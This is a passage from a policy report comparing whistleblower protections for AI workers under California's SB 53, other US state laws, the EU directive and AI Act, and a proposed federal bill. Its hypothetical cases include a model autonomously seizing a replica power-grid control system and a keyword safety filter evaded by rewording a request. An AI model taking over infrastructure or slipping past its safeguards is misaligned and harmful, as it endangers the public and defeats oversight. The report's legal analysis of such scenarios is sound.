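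An employee can reach the attorney general through an existing hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the attorney general's office must keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request. The attorney general may share it with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. These limits partly address employers' fear that whistleblowing will leak valuable or dangerous information.

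SB 53 does not require the attorney general to investigate a report or reply to it. In the model *p* × *V* + *R* > *q* × *L*, the law therefore does more to reduce *L*, the loss from retaliation, than to raise *p*, the chance that a report helps.

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report dangers and violations anonymously. The developer must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. In practice, this calls for something like a numbered case and a mailbox that the employee can check without giving a name. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone the report accuses.

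The internal channel is open to anyone who believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause for their belief. An employee who uses the channel to report an honest but poorly founded fear may therefore have no protection under the law if the company identifies her.

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. Individual reports are confidential, so employees may be using the law even if there is no news of it. The yearly report may also include little information if few employees have come forward, since details could identify them.

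### What a whistleblower can win

SB 53 uses the same contributing-factor standard as Sarbanes-Oxley, so once an employee shows that her report played some part in the company's action against her, the company bears the heavier burden of proof.

The law's best feature may be how quickly it lets a whistleblower seek relief. An employee can ask a state court for a temporary order as soon as the company retaliates, and need only show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order could require the company to reinstate the employee while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend it. Trevor Murray, the UBS strategist, spent thirteen years in litigation and ended with nothing. An early order would help someone in his position far more than a large award at the end.

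If an employee wins her case, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. The new chapter does not mention back pay or lost equity, though unvested equity could be worth more to her than everything else in the case. It preserves remedies under other laws, so she would have to seek that compensation there.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, conceals an incident or breaks its own framework. These penalties don't cover retaliation, so a large developer that punishes a whistleblower for reporting a hidden incident could owe the state a penalty only for hiding the incident.

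Even for the violations it covers, $1 million is a small sum, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised when it went public. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) calls the civil penalties in state laws "wholly insufficient" to deter companies this rich. Bad publicity and the loss of staff trust may deter developers more, though neither depends on SB 53.

### Three people who see the same danger

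Nadia, Owen and Ruth work on the same model at a large developer in San Francisco. Nadia and Owen are employees. Nadia tests models for dangerous abilities, and Owen works on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of data. Ruth runs the same tests as Nadia, but as a freelance contractor.

All three see a test in which the model, with no human guidance, takes over a replica of a power grid's control system. They have good reason to think it could do the same to a real grid and cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company decides to release the model anyway. Each writes to the attorney general, and the company gets rid of all three.

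Suppose first that the release breaks no rule. SB 53 protects Nadia, because assessing such risks is her job and the danger fits the definition. It does not protect Owen, who knows the same facts but has no responsibility for safety. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers him as an employee but requires a suspected violation of law. His lawyer could argue that the release would lead to computer crimes, but a court might well reject that. Ruth is not an employee, so neither law protects her.

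Now suppose the company's published framework promised that outside experts would check the safeguards before any such release, and the company skipped the check. Nadia has two laws to choose from. Owen has a claim too, because SB 53 makes it illegal to break that promise and section 1102.5 protects employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 explicitly preserves this protection for employees outside its own definition.

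| | The release is dangerous but legal | The release breaks the company's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia, safety evaluator | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
| Owen, pre-training engineer | Probably unprotected | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Ruth, contractor | Unprotected | Unprotected |

Owen should therefore read the framework before he writes his letter. If he describes only the danger, he may struggle to show later that he was reporting a violation.

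Ruth could also argue that she was legally the developer's employee. California law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show otherwise, with exceptions for some professions. If a court agreed with Ruth, she would have the same protection as Nadia, but she could hardly count on that when deciding whether to write.

### The late amendments

An earlier version of the bill would have protected contractors such as Ruth. The Assembly committee's analysis, dated 11 September 2025, lists the removal of this protection among recent amendments. Other amendments raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

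Critics objected soon after the law passed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, was less harsh, crediting the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to provide a secure channel and remind employees of their rights.

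The case for the amendments was mainly political. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained them as a response to opponents, including the industry groups Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the committee that the bill would "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success", but he did not address contractors in his statement. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's tougher bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, so supporters had good reason to prefer a narrow law to another veto.

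That may explain why legislators dropped contractors, but a contractor's warning is no less valuable. SB 53 itself relies on outsiders, since it requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in testing each new model. Yet it does not protect an evaluator who finds that a developer has misreported her results. Gitau and colleagues criticise the pending federal bill for leaving out the staff of third-party evaluators, who have a contract with the evaluator and not with the developer. California's law is narrower because it also omits the developer's own contractors.

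"Illusion" is a fair description of what SB 53 offers Ruth, but not of what it offers Nadia.

### Section 1102.5 in court

Section 1102.5 also matters to AI workers because it applies to every employer in California. SB 53 does not cover a company that builds AI products without training a frontier model, however dangerous its products are.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure rejected several of his safety proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid robot to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The law firm DDG, citing the complaint, says Figure dismissed him on 2 September, a few days after his most detailed written warnings, which concerned the force the robot could exert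 and the company's decision to stop work on safety certification. Figure told him the reason was a "change in direction".

This is Gruendel's account, and Figure has said that it dismissed him for poor performance. His claim under section 1102.5 requires him to link his warnings to some law, but not to show that the robot was a catastrophic risk. That link is easier to make for a machine that could injure a worker than for a model that might help a terrorist, because employers already have a legal duty to keep workplaces safe.

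Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, made a similar claim in a lawsuit filed in June 2026. He joined the company in 2024 and worked on post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* reports that xAI fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his safety findings to its leaders.

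Both men were dismissed before SB 53 took effect, so neither could rely on it. Someone in Kim's position today might be able to argue that his findings revealed a breach of the company's framework. He could then name a specific violation, which is often the hardest part of a section 1102.5 case about AI.

*Han v. Pfizer*, a recent case from the drug industry, shows how such a lawsuit can fail. A compliance analyst had reported suspected illegal activity inside Pfizer, which said it dismissed him for poor performance. According to the law firm Proskauer, a federal judge in California ruled for the company without a trial, despite evidence that the analyst's reports were legally protected.

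In June 2026 another federal judge in the state let a case proceed from a worker who provided roadside assistance for driverless cars. Transdev Alternative Services dismissed him after he told his supervisor about a dangerous street takeover. According to Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Whistleblowing (C.D. Cal.)* (2026), the judge found a genuine dispute over whether the report was protected and whether the company's stated reason was a pretext. A worker who makes a safety report to a supervisor can therefore get past the stage at which Han lost, but may still lose the case.

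### Connecticut, Illinois and New York

Three other states passed or revised frontier AI laws in 2026. All three use California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but they treat whistleblowers very differently.

Connecticut's rules, one section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), took effect on 1 October 2026. They cover employees in roughly the same jobs as California's law does, and they require large developers to have an anonymous internal channel that provides "reasonable" updates by January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes two differences from California's law. Connecticut does not require developers to publish a safety framework, so employees have no framework violations to report. Its definition of catastrophic risk also does not include a model escaping control.

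Connecticut's ban on retaliation is oddly worded. It forbids a developer to adopt or enforce a "rule, regulation, policy or contract" under which a manager may retaliate, whereas California forbids the developer to retaliate at all. A developer that fired an evaluator without having any such policy could argue that it had not broken Connecticut's ban. The drafters appear to have turned California's list of people who may receive a report into a list of people who may not retaliate. A court might read the section more broadly, since its obvious purpose is to protect whistleblowers.

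Connecticut's attorney general can seek a court order and a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, which is less than half a day's pay for the median engineer at Anthropic. Employees' right to sue comes from an older state law that protects reports of suspected violations. According to the legal website USLegal, an employee must first exhaust any administrative remedies and then sue within 90 days.

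Illinois protects whistleblowers under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's whistleblower rules, including the monthly updates. It also lets covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency, while California's list of recipients does not include such an agency.

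The act leaves out California's rules on proof, temporary orders and legal fees. It creates no right for individuals to sue, but it amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which already lets employees sue. The Whistleblower Act covers good-faith reports of danger from employees in any job, so Owen would have a claim in Illinois even if the release broke no rule.

The amendment adds that no employer may retaliate against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI act. The act's clauses on reports of danger name the recipients, such as supervisors and government agencies, but this clause does not. Read literally, it could protect an employee who tells a journalist, which would be rare in American law, though a court may not read it that way.

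The Illinois act also contains a drafting mistake that could expose employees who report. It keeps confidential any employee report "made under Section 30", but employees report under Section 20, and Section 30 has nothing to do with reports. Until legislators correct the number, someone could argue that the public is entitled to see employees' reports. An employee can better protect her anonymity by leaving identifying details out of her report.

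New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not protect whistleblowers. It requires safety frameworks and incident reports, much as California's law does, and lets members of the public report incidents to a new state office. An employee could also report incidents there, but the act does not forbid her employer from punishing her for it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

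She would have to rely on the protections in other laws, which the RAISE Act leaves intact. The main one is section 740 of New York's Labor Law. Since 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and many independent contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's practice breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It generally requires them to try to tell the employer before going to a public body.

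| | California | Connecticut | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | October 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Whistleblower rules in the AI law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymous internal channel | Monthly updates | "Reasonable" updates, from January 2027 | Monthly updates | Not required |
| State penalty for retaliation in the AI law | None | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
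| Safety evaluator reports a legal danger | Protected | Doubtful | Protected | Protected by the general law |
| Pre-training engineer reports the same danger | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected | Protected by the general law | Protected by the general law |

For an employee like Owen, a state's general whistleblower law matters more than its AI law. New York has no whistleblower rules written for AI, yet it would protect him better than California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. California could close most of that gap by extending its general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, to cover reports of substantial dangers as well as violations, as Illinois and New York have done in theirs. Any of these state protections could shrink if Congress overrides state AI laws.

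## The European Union's whistleblower directive and the AI Act

Under the European Union's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019), a contractor such as Ruth can claim much the same protection as an employee. The directive requires the 27 member states to pass national laws that meet a common minimum standard, so a whistleblower normally sues under her own country's law. Since 2 August 2026, these protections have also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

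### Who has protection, and for what

The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work and could suffer for reporting it. They include employees, freelancers, shareholders, board members, trainees, volunteers and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. The breach may be at another organisation that the person deals with through work, so an employee of a third-party evaluator could report a developer whose model she tests. The ban on retaliation also protects people who help a whistleblower, and colleagues or relatives whom the employer might punish in her place.

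To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers, such as product safety or data protection. The breach may have happened already or be very likely to happen. Her motives are irrelevant, so an engineer who reports partly to spite her manager is still protected. The directive doesn't protect people who pass on unsubstantiated rumours, and member states must penalise those who knowingly report falsehoods.

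"Breach" has a slightly wider meaning than "violation" in most American laws. It includes conduct that is formally legal but would "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules.

### Choosing a channel and proving retaliation

Every company with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel that keeps the whistleblower's identity confidential. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person follow it up, and tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do within three months of the acknowledgment. National authorities must run external channels with similar deadlines, though they can take six months to respond when justified.

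Whistleblowers can report only to their employer or go straight to an authority, and the directive protects them either way. Governments must encourage them to report internally first if the company can deal with the problem and they see no risk of retaliation. Paul Somers lost his Dodd-Frank claim in the US Supreme Court because he had reported only to his managers. The directive would not have denied him protection for that reason.

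If an employer punishes a whistleblower, she has to show only that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". She does not have to prove that the report played a part in the decision, the issue on which Trevor Murray lost his award.

The European employer's burden is less clear. Under the directive's preamble, the employer should also show that its action was not linked to the report "in any way". A manager who fires an employee partly for lateness and partly for reporting a danger may have had justified grounds, but he could not show that the report played no part. In *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, a list of demands, the campaign group Whistleblowing International Network asks the European Commission, the EU's executive, to clarify the burden of proof.

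The directive also overrides contracts. A non-disclosure agreement cannot stop a whistleblower from revealing information that she reasonably believes is necessary to expose a breach, even if the information includes trade secrets. An employer also cannot make her waive her rights or agree in advance to settle disputes about them in private arbitration. She may copy documents she has lawful access to, even if her contract forbids it, but she can still be prosecuted if she commits a crime such as hacking to obtain documents.

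### When a whistleblower can go public

American law rarely protects people who take their concerns to the press, and the pending federal AI bill would not change that. The directive protects public disclosure of a breach in any of these situations:

- she has reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage
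- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company

The Right to Warn letter did not specify who decides whether other routes have failed. Under the directive, a court decides, using the deadlines and objective criteria. An authority that investigates properly and closes the case as clearly minor may have responded appropriately, even if the whistleblower disagrees.

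A whistleblower is free to publish only what she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer could disclose that her company had hidden a model's failure on a biological weapons test, but she would have trouble justifying publishing the instructions the model produced. This limit partly answers the objection that public warnings could help criminals.

### How the AI Act connects to the directive

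Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them. It took effect on 2 August 2026. A few weeks earlier, the EU had adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many of the act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments did not change Article 87 or its date.

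The delay still affects whistleblowers indirectly, because a company cannot break rules that do not yet apply to it. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to staff of frontier developers, have applied since August 2025. But developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, so a report about one of those models may not yet concern a breach.

The AI Act also did not amend the directive's annex, which lists the EU laws the directive covers, to include itself. Some national laws may protect only reports about the laws on their own version of the list. The information site artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that member states may lag in extending protection to reports about the AI Act. A whistleblower could argue that Article 87 protects her anyway, because the AI Act is a regulation and applies directly without a national law. Article 87 is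 only four months old, so courts have had little time to consider that argument.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to these developers can send a report and documents in any EU language without giving their name. They get a secure inbox where they can follow the report's progress and answer questions while staying anonymous.

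The office also has a general complaints form, which is easy to confuse with the whistleblower tool. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) says the form requires users to identify themselves and does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. An engineer who used it by mistake would give up her anonymity.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes how the AI Office handles reports. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, advised on the reporting tool's policies. Three designated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The office has promised to confirm receipt within seven days and to give feedback within three months, or six at most. It can refer a report outside its remit to a national authority.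 AIWI calls the framework promising but says it cannot verify how well the protections work.

The office can do far more with a good report than California's attorney general can under SB 53. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. If a whistleblower names the file containing a failed test, the office can ask for that file, and the Commission can fine a developer that gives an incomplete answer. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

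The office has begun to use these powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the model *p* × *V* + *R* > *q* × *L*, a recipient with such powers raises *p*, the chance that a report helps, if it has enough staff to follow up on reports.

AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information through the tool about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they break the AI Act. But the directive protects a whistleblower only if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach. For the tool's first eight months, no protection specific to the AI Act applied, so anyone who reported a breach of the act had to rely mainly on staying anonymous.

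### An engineer in Europe with an American employer

Marta, a hypothetical engineer, works for the European subsidiary of a US developer, where she tests models. She discovers that the developer has released a new model across the EU without completing the safety evaluations that the AI Act requires for the most capable models. She sends the AI Office a spreadsheet that proves it. Only four people had the spreadsheet, so her manager works out who sent it, and the subsidiary fires her.

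Her position is strong. The directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. She remains protected even though she reported anonymously and her employer then identified her. The subsidiary has to justify the dismissal, and it cannot use her non-disclosure agreement against her. If the subsidiary has fewer than 50 workers, it may not have needed an internal reporting channel, but that does not weaken her claim. The main risk is that her country's law does not yet cover the AI Act.

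Getting full compensation may be harder, because about half of her pay could be equity in the American parent company, under an agreement governed by US law. The directive requires full compensation for her losses, which should include cancelled shares, but she might have to claim it from the parent company.

AIWI says the protection applies to people whose contracts are under EU law. If Marta had signed with the parent company under Californian law, she could argue that EU rules generally do not let a contract remove the mandatory protections of the country where an employee normally works. She would probably be right, but her case would take longer and cost more.

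Marta's legal position is also less certain if the company has not released the model. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. If the company uses a dangerous model only for research in California, Marta may have no breach to report. If the company plans to release it in Europe next week without the required evaluations, she can report a breach that is very likely to happen.

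Suppose the company completed every evaluation, told the AI Office about the danger and released the model anyway. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them, so Marta could argue that the safeguards are too weak to comply. Her argument would be stronger than that of an engineer in California, where the developer writes its own safety framework. But experts may disagree about how much protection is enough, and if the safeguards meet the legal standard, the company has broken no rule. She could also argue that the release defeats the act's purpose of protecting health and safety. This argument is weaker because the directive's preamble links defeating a law's purpose to abusive practices, and a company that discloses a risk openly is not obviously abusing the law.

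National law may help her. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, and French law covers reports of threats to the public interest. In a country that has adopted only the directive's minimum, she could lose her job for the same report and have no claim.

A colleague in California can also use the AI Office's tool, but the directive does not protect her, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among those she can safely report to. AIWI notes that she might get protection by also reporting to the SEC if the company has misled investors. The directive does not cover staff in London either, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

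| What the AI Office receives | Does the directive protect the sender? |
|---|---|
| Marta reports that a released model skipped required evaluations | Yes, though some national laws may not yet cover the AI Act |
| A colleague in California reports the same thing | No |
| Marta reports a dangerous model that the company uses only for research | Doubtful |
| Marta reports a released model that is dangerous but breaks no rule | No, but some national laws do |

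### How the directive works in practice

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to pass laws implementing the directive, and many missed the deadline. In March 2023 the Commission took six of them to the EU's Court of Justice. All 27 states now have a law, but none fully complies with the directive, according to *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (April 2026), a status report by campaigners at the EU Whistleblowing Monitor. The court has imposed significant fines for delay, but the Commission has not yet taken action against any state for passing a law that falls short of the directive.

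The Commission reached a similar view of the national laws in a review published in July 2024. According to JD Supra, the Commission found weaknesses in the range of breaches covered, the conditions for protection, the exemptions from liability and the penalties. Any of these could affect Marta. If her country's exemption from liability is too narrow, for instance, her employer might be able to sue her over the spreadsheet despite the directive.

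Protection can also weaken after a country has passed its law. The Monitor reports that campaigners are worried about a German ruling that limits protection for external reports. Slovakia's government tried to abolish the country's whistleblowing authority but backed down after the EU took enforcement action and a court suspended the plan.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, took a more favourable view after visiting five countries. Its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* describes the national laws as generally an important step forward that has brought clearer rules and stronger reporting channels, but also reports major gaps in how countries apply them.

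These reviews mostly compare laws and collect opinions. They do not show how many whistleblowers kept their jobs or won compensation, and the EU has no public equivalent of OSHA's figures on how complaints end. Member states must send the Commission yearly statistics on external reports only if the figures are available centrally, and campaigners are still asking the Commission to publish what it receives. The Commission was supposed to report on the effects of the national laws by December 2025. It opened a public consultation for that evaluation only in January 2026, according to PwC Plus' *Whistleblower Protection Directive*.

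### Why there are no rewards

The directive does not provide rewards, and it excludes registered informants whom the authorities pay for information. The EU's legislators did not explain in the preamble why they left rewards out, but they based protection on freedom of expression and on the weak position of people who depend on an employer for their income. Those reasons support stopping employers from punishing whistleblowers, but they do not obviously justify paying whistleblowers. French law goes further and denies whistleblower status to anyone who reports in return for direct payment.

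The case for rewards is that compensation at best returns a whistleblower to where she started, often after years in court, and Marta may never find another job in AI. American research on fraud suggests that rewards bring in more useful reports. Fines could also fund the rewards, since even 10% of a €900 million fine would be €90 million.

But large rewards would also attract weak reports. Even a small fraction of the tips the SEC receives each year would overwhelm three people at the AI Office. Developers could attack the credibility of a witness who stood to gain millions. For now, the office would probably learn more by hiring people to investigate the reports it already receives, especially since anonymity gives insiders some protection at little cost.

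Member states may offer whistleblowers more than the directive's minimum, so any of them could introduce rewards. But they could not fund the rewards by fining developers of general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act's rules on those models, because only the Commission can impose those fines.

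## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill pending in the US Congress, would protect AI workers in every state who report serious dangers, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by the Republican Charles Grassley, introduced it on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House version, H.R. 3460. Like the European directive, the bill offers no rewards. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before 3 January 2027.

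Sen. Chuck Grassley's office presented the bill as a response to secrecy agreements like OpenAI's, which it said discouraged employees from contacting the government (*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Stephen Kohn had argued that courts in most states already protect employees' warnings, but he still welcomed the bill as a "turning point".

### Who could report, and what

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike California's SB 53, it has no threshold for computing power and does not require the whistleblower to work on safety. Nadia, the hypothetical safety evaluator in San Francisco, would qualify, and so would Owen, the pre-training engineer, and Ruth, the contractor.

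Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, whistleblowers could report two things. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", which the bill defines as a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. For example, an engineer could report that former contractors can still download a frontier model's weights, even if none of them has done so. The definition does not cover a model that breaks into other companies' computers, because it concerns only people acquiring a model.

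The second is an "AI violation", which means one of the following:

- a violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The clause about danger is the bill's main advance. If Owen's employer releases a model that can take over a power grid, he could report the danger without naming a law that the release breaks. The danger also need not meet SB 53's high threshold, so a model that could contaminate one town's water might qualify. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the phrase "substantial and specific" has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

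The bill would protect whistleblowers who turn out to be mistaken, as long as their belief was reasonable. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as good faith, which is slightly less strict.

A protected report can go to:

- the US attorney general or another appropriate official
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
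- the whistleblower's supervisor
- a colleague who she reasonably believes can investigate the problem or act on it

The bill also protects people who testify in or assist an official investigation. A state attorney general's office may count as a law enforcement agency because the bill, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not specify a federal one. The bill does not list journalists or third-party evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures. It does not require the listed recipients to investigate what they receive, and it does not create an AI regulator.

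### From complaint to court

If the bill became law and Owen's employer fired him on 1 March 2028 for telling a member of Congress about the power grid danger, he would first have to complain to the Labor Department. The department would handle his case under the procedure in AIR21, the aviation whistleblower law, including its contributing-factor standard.

Unlike AIR21, the bill lets Owen sue in federal court and ask for a jury if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision after 180 days. He cannot do this if his own bad faith caused the delay.

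Under the bill, Owen cannot sue until he has complained to the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, so AIR21's 90 days would appear to apply, giving him until about the end of May 2028. If he spent four months looking for a new job before he called a lawyer, he could lose his claim. The Legal 500 contrasts the bill's six-year period for filing a claim with the three years that federal employees generally have, but the six years apply to lawsuits, not to the complaint that must come first.

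The deadline for suing is also unclear. Owen may not sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after he learned, or should have learned, the important facts. Read literally, the bill requires him to meet both deadlines, so he would have only three years if he knew at once why he lost his job. Gitau and colleagues assume that the later deadline applies. The bill's absolute limit of ten years supports that reading, since it would serve no purpose if every claim expired after six.

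If Owen wins, he gets his job back with the same seniority, twice his lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes his legal costs. Doubling his lost pay helps him most if he is out of work for a long time, because courts usually subtract what a dismissed worker earns elsewhere. An engineer on $557,000 a year who finds a job that pays the same after a month would receive only about $93,000 in double back pay.

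The Act would bar employers from using contracts to take away a whistleblower's rights under it. An employer could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement to punish a protected report, or force the whistleblower's claim into private arbitration or mediation.

### A failure to "appropriately respond"

The AI bill uses the standard that protects federal employees but adds the condition that someone has failed to respond appropriately to the danger. Gitau and colleagues call this condition unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and they fear that a company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the whistleblower had nothing to report.

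Suppose the developer learns that its model can take over a power grid and adds a filter that blocks any request containing the word "electricity". Ruth finds that the filter fails if she describes the grid without using that word. She tells Congress, and the company ends her contract. The company argues that the filter was an appropriate response.

The bill protects reports of conduct that Ruth "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation, and that standard covers the whole definition, including whether the response was adequate. She would not have to prove that the filter was inadequate, only that a sensible person with her knowledge could have thought so, and her own test of the filter is strong evidence of that. Her position is therefore better than Gitau and colleagues suggest when they write that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response.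 Still, the dispute would take time and money, and before she reported, no lawyer could have told her with confidence how a court would read "appropriately".

The condition could do more harm at an earlier stage. Suppose Nadia discovers the danger on a Monday and tells her supervisor that day, and he fires her on Tuesday. The company has not failed to respond when she speaks, because nobody else knows about the danger. Read literally, the bill might not protect the first person to raise an alarm, when the company has the most time to act. A judge might avoid this strange result by relying on the bill's purpose, but Nadia could not count on it.

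Congress would lose little by deleting the condition. Employers could argue that frontier developers often find dangerous abilities when they test for them, and that without the condition an employee might claim protection for sending Congress every alarming test result, including those the company was handling well. But the reasonable-belief test already deals with much of this problem, because an employee who knows the company has fixed a danger can't reasonably believe that the danger is still substantial.

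### Who else the bill could protect

Many people who test frontier models do not work for the developer. An evaluation organisation may examine a model under an unpaid agreement with the developer. The bill would probably stop the organisation from firing an evaluator who reported the developer to Congress, since the organisation pays her salary. It would not stop the developer from ending her access to its models, because the developer is not her employer.

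Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any entity whose contract lets it influence that person's work for the developer. Sayidali and colleagues are also concerned about unpaid academics and invited testers, because a developer can end their access by suspending their accounts. They accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to suspend an account.

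Sarbanes-Oxley shows why the definition matters. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under it, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Grassley, who had helped write the provision, objected, and Congress extended it to subsidiaries in 2010. Unlike those employees, AI evaluators are often given access voluntarily, and a developer that could be sued for withdrawing access might grant less of it. The proposal would therefore work best alongside a law that requires outside evaluation.

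Gitau and colleagues would also protect reports of violations of state AI laws. As the bill stands, an employee who reports that her company broke its published safety framework may have no federal claim unless the breach also created a danger. She could argue that breaking a public promise deceives consumers, which federal law forbids, but that argument is less direct. The table compares the bill with California law, assuming in the case of the dangerous release that the company's response was inadequate.

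| | Dangerous but legal release, California law | Dangerous but legal release, federal bill | Broken framework without clear danger, California law | Broken framework without clear danger, federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, safety evaluator | Protected | Protected | Protected | Doubtful |
| Owen, pre-training engineer | Probably unprotected | Protected | Protected | Doubtful |
| Ruth, contractor | Unprotected | Protected | Unprotected | Doubtful |

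Gitau and colleagues concede that including state laws would cause legal complications. Labor Department investigators would have to judge whether an employee had reasonably interpreted the AI laws of several states. But the law for federal employees already covers violations of "any law", and the proposed addition is limited to state laws about AI.

### Equity, visas and fines

The bill does not mention equity. If an engineer earning Anthropic's median pay of about $557,000, half of it in equity, is out of work for two years, her doubled back pay would be about $2.2 million with equity included and about $1.1 million without it. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages, and propose naming equity explicitly in the bill. Their wording would settle whether equity counts, but not how a court should value private-company shares that holders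 cannot freely trade.

They also propose help for foreign staff on work visas. Withdrawing a visa petition because of a protected report would count as retaliation. An employee who made a credible case could stay and work for up to two years without first winning her complaint, with renewals while it was pending.

Someone about to lose her visa for another reason could file a weak complaint to gain time. Gitau and colleagues would require documents showing both the report and the employer's later action, which should stop the most blatant cases. They model the plan on the POWER Act, which is itself only a proposal, so the plan is less tested than the provisions they borrow from existing laws.

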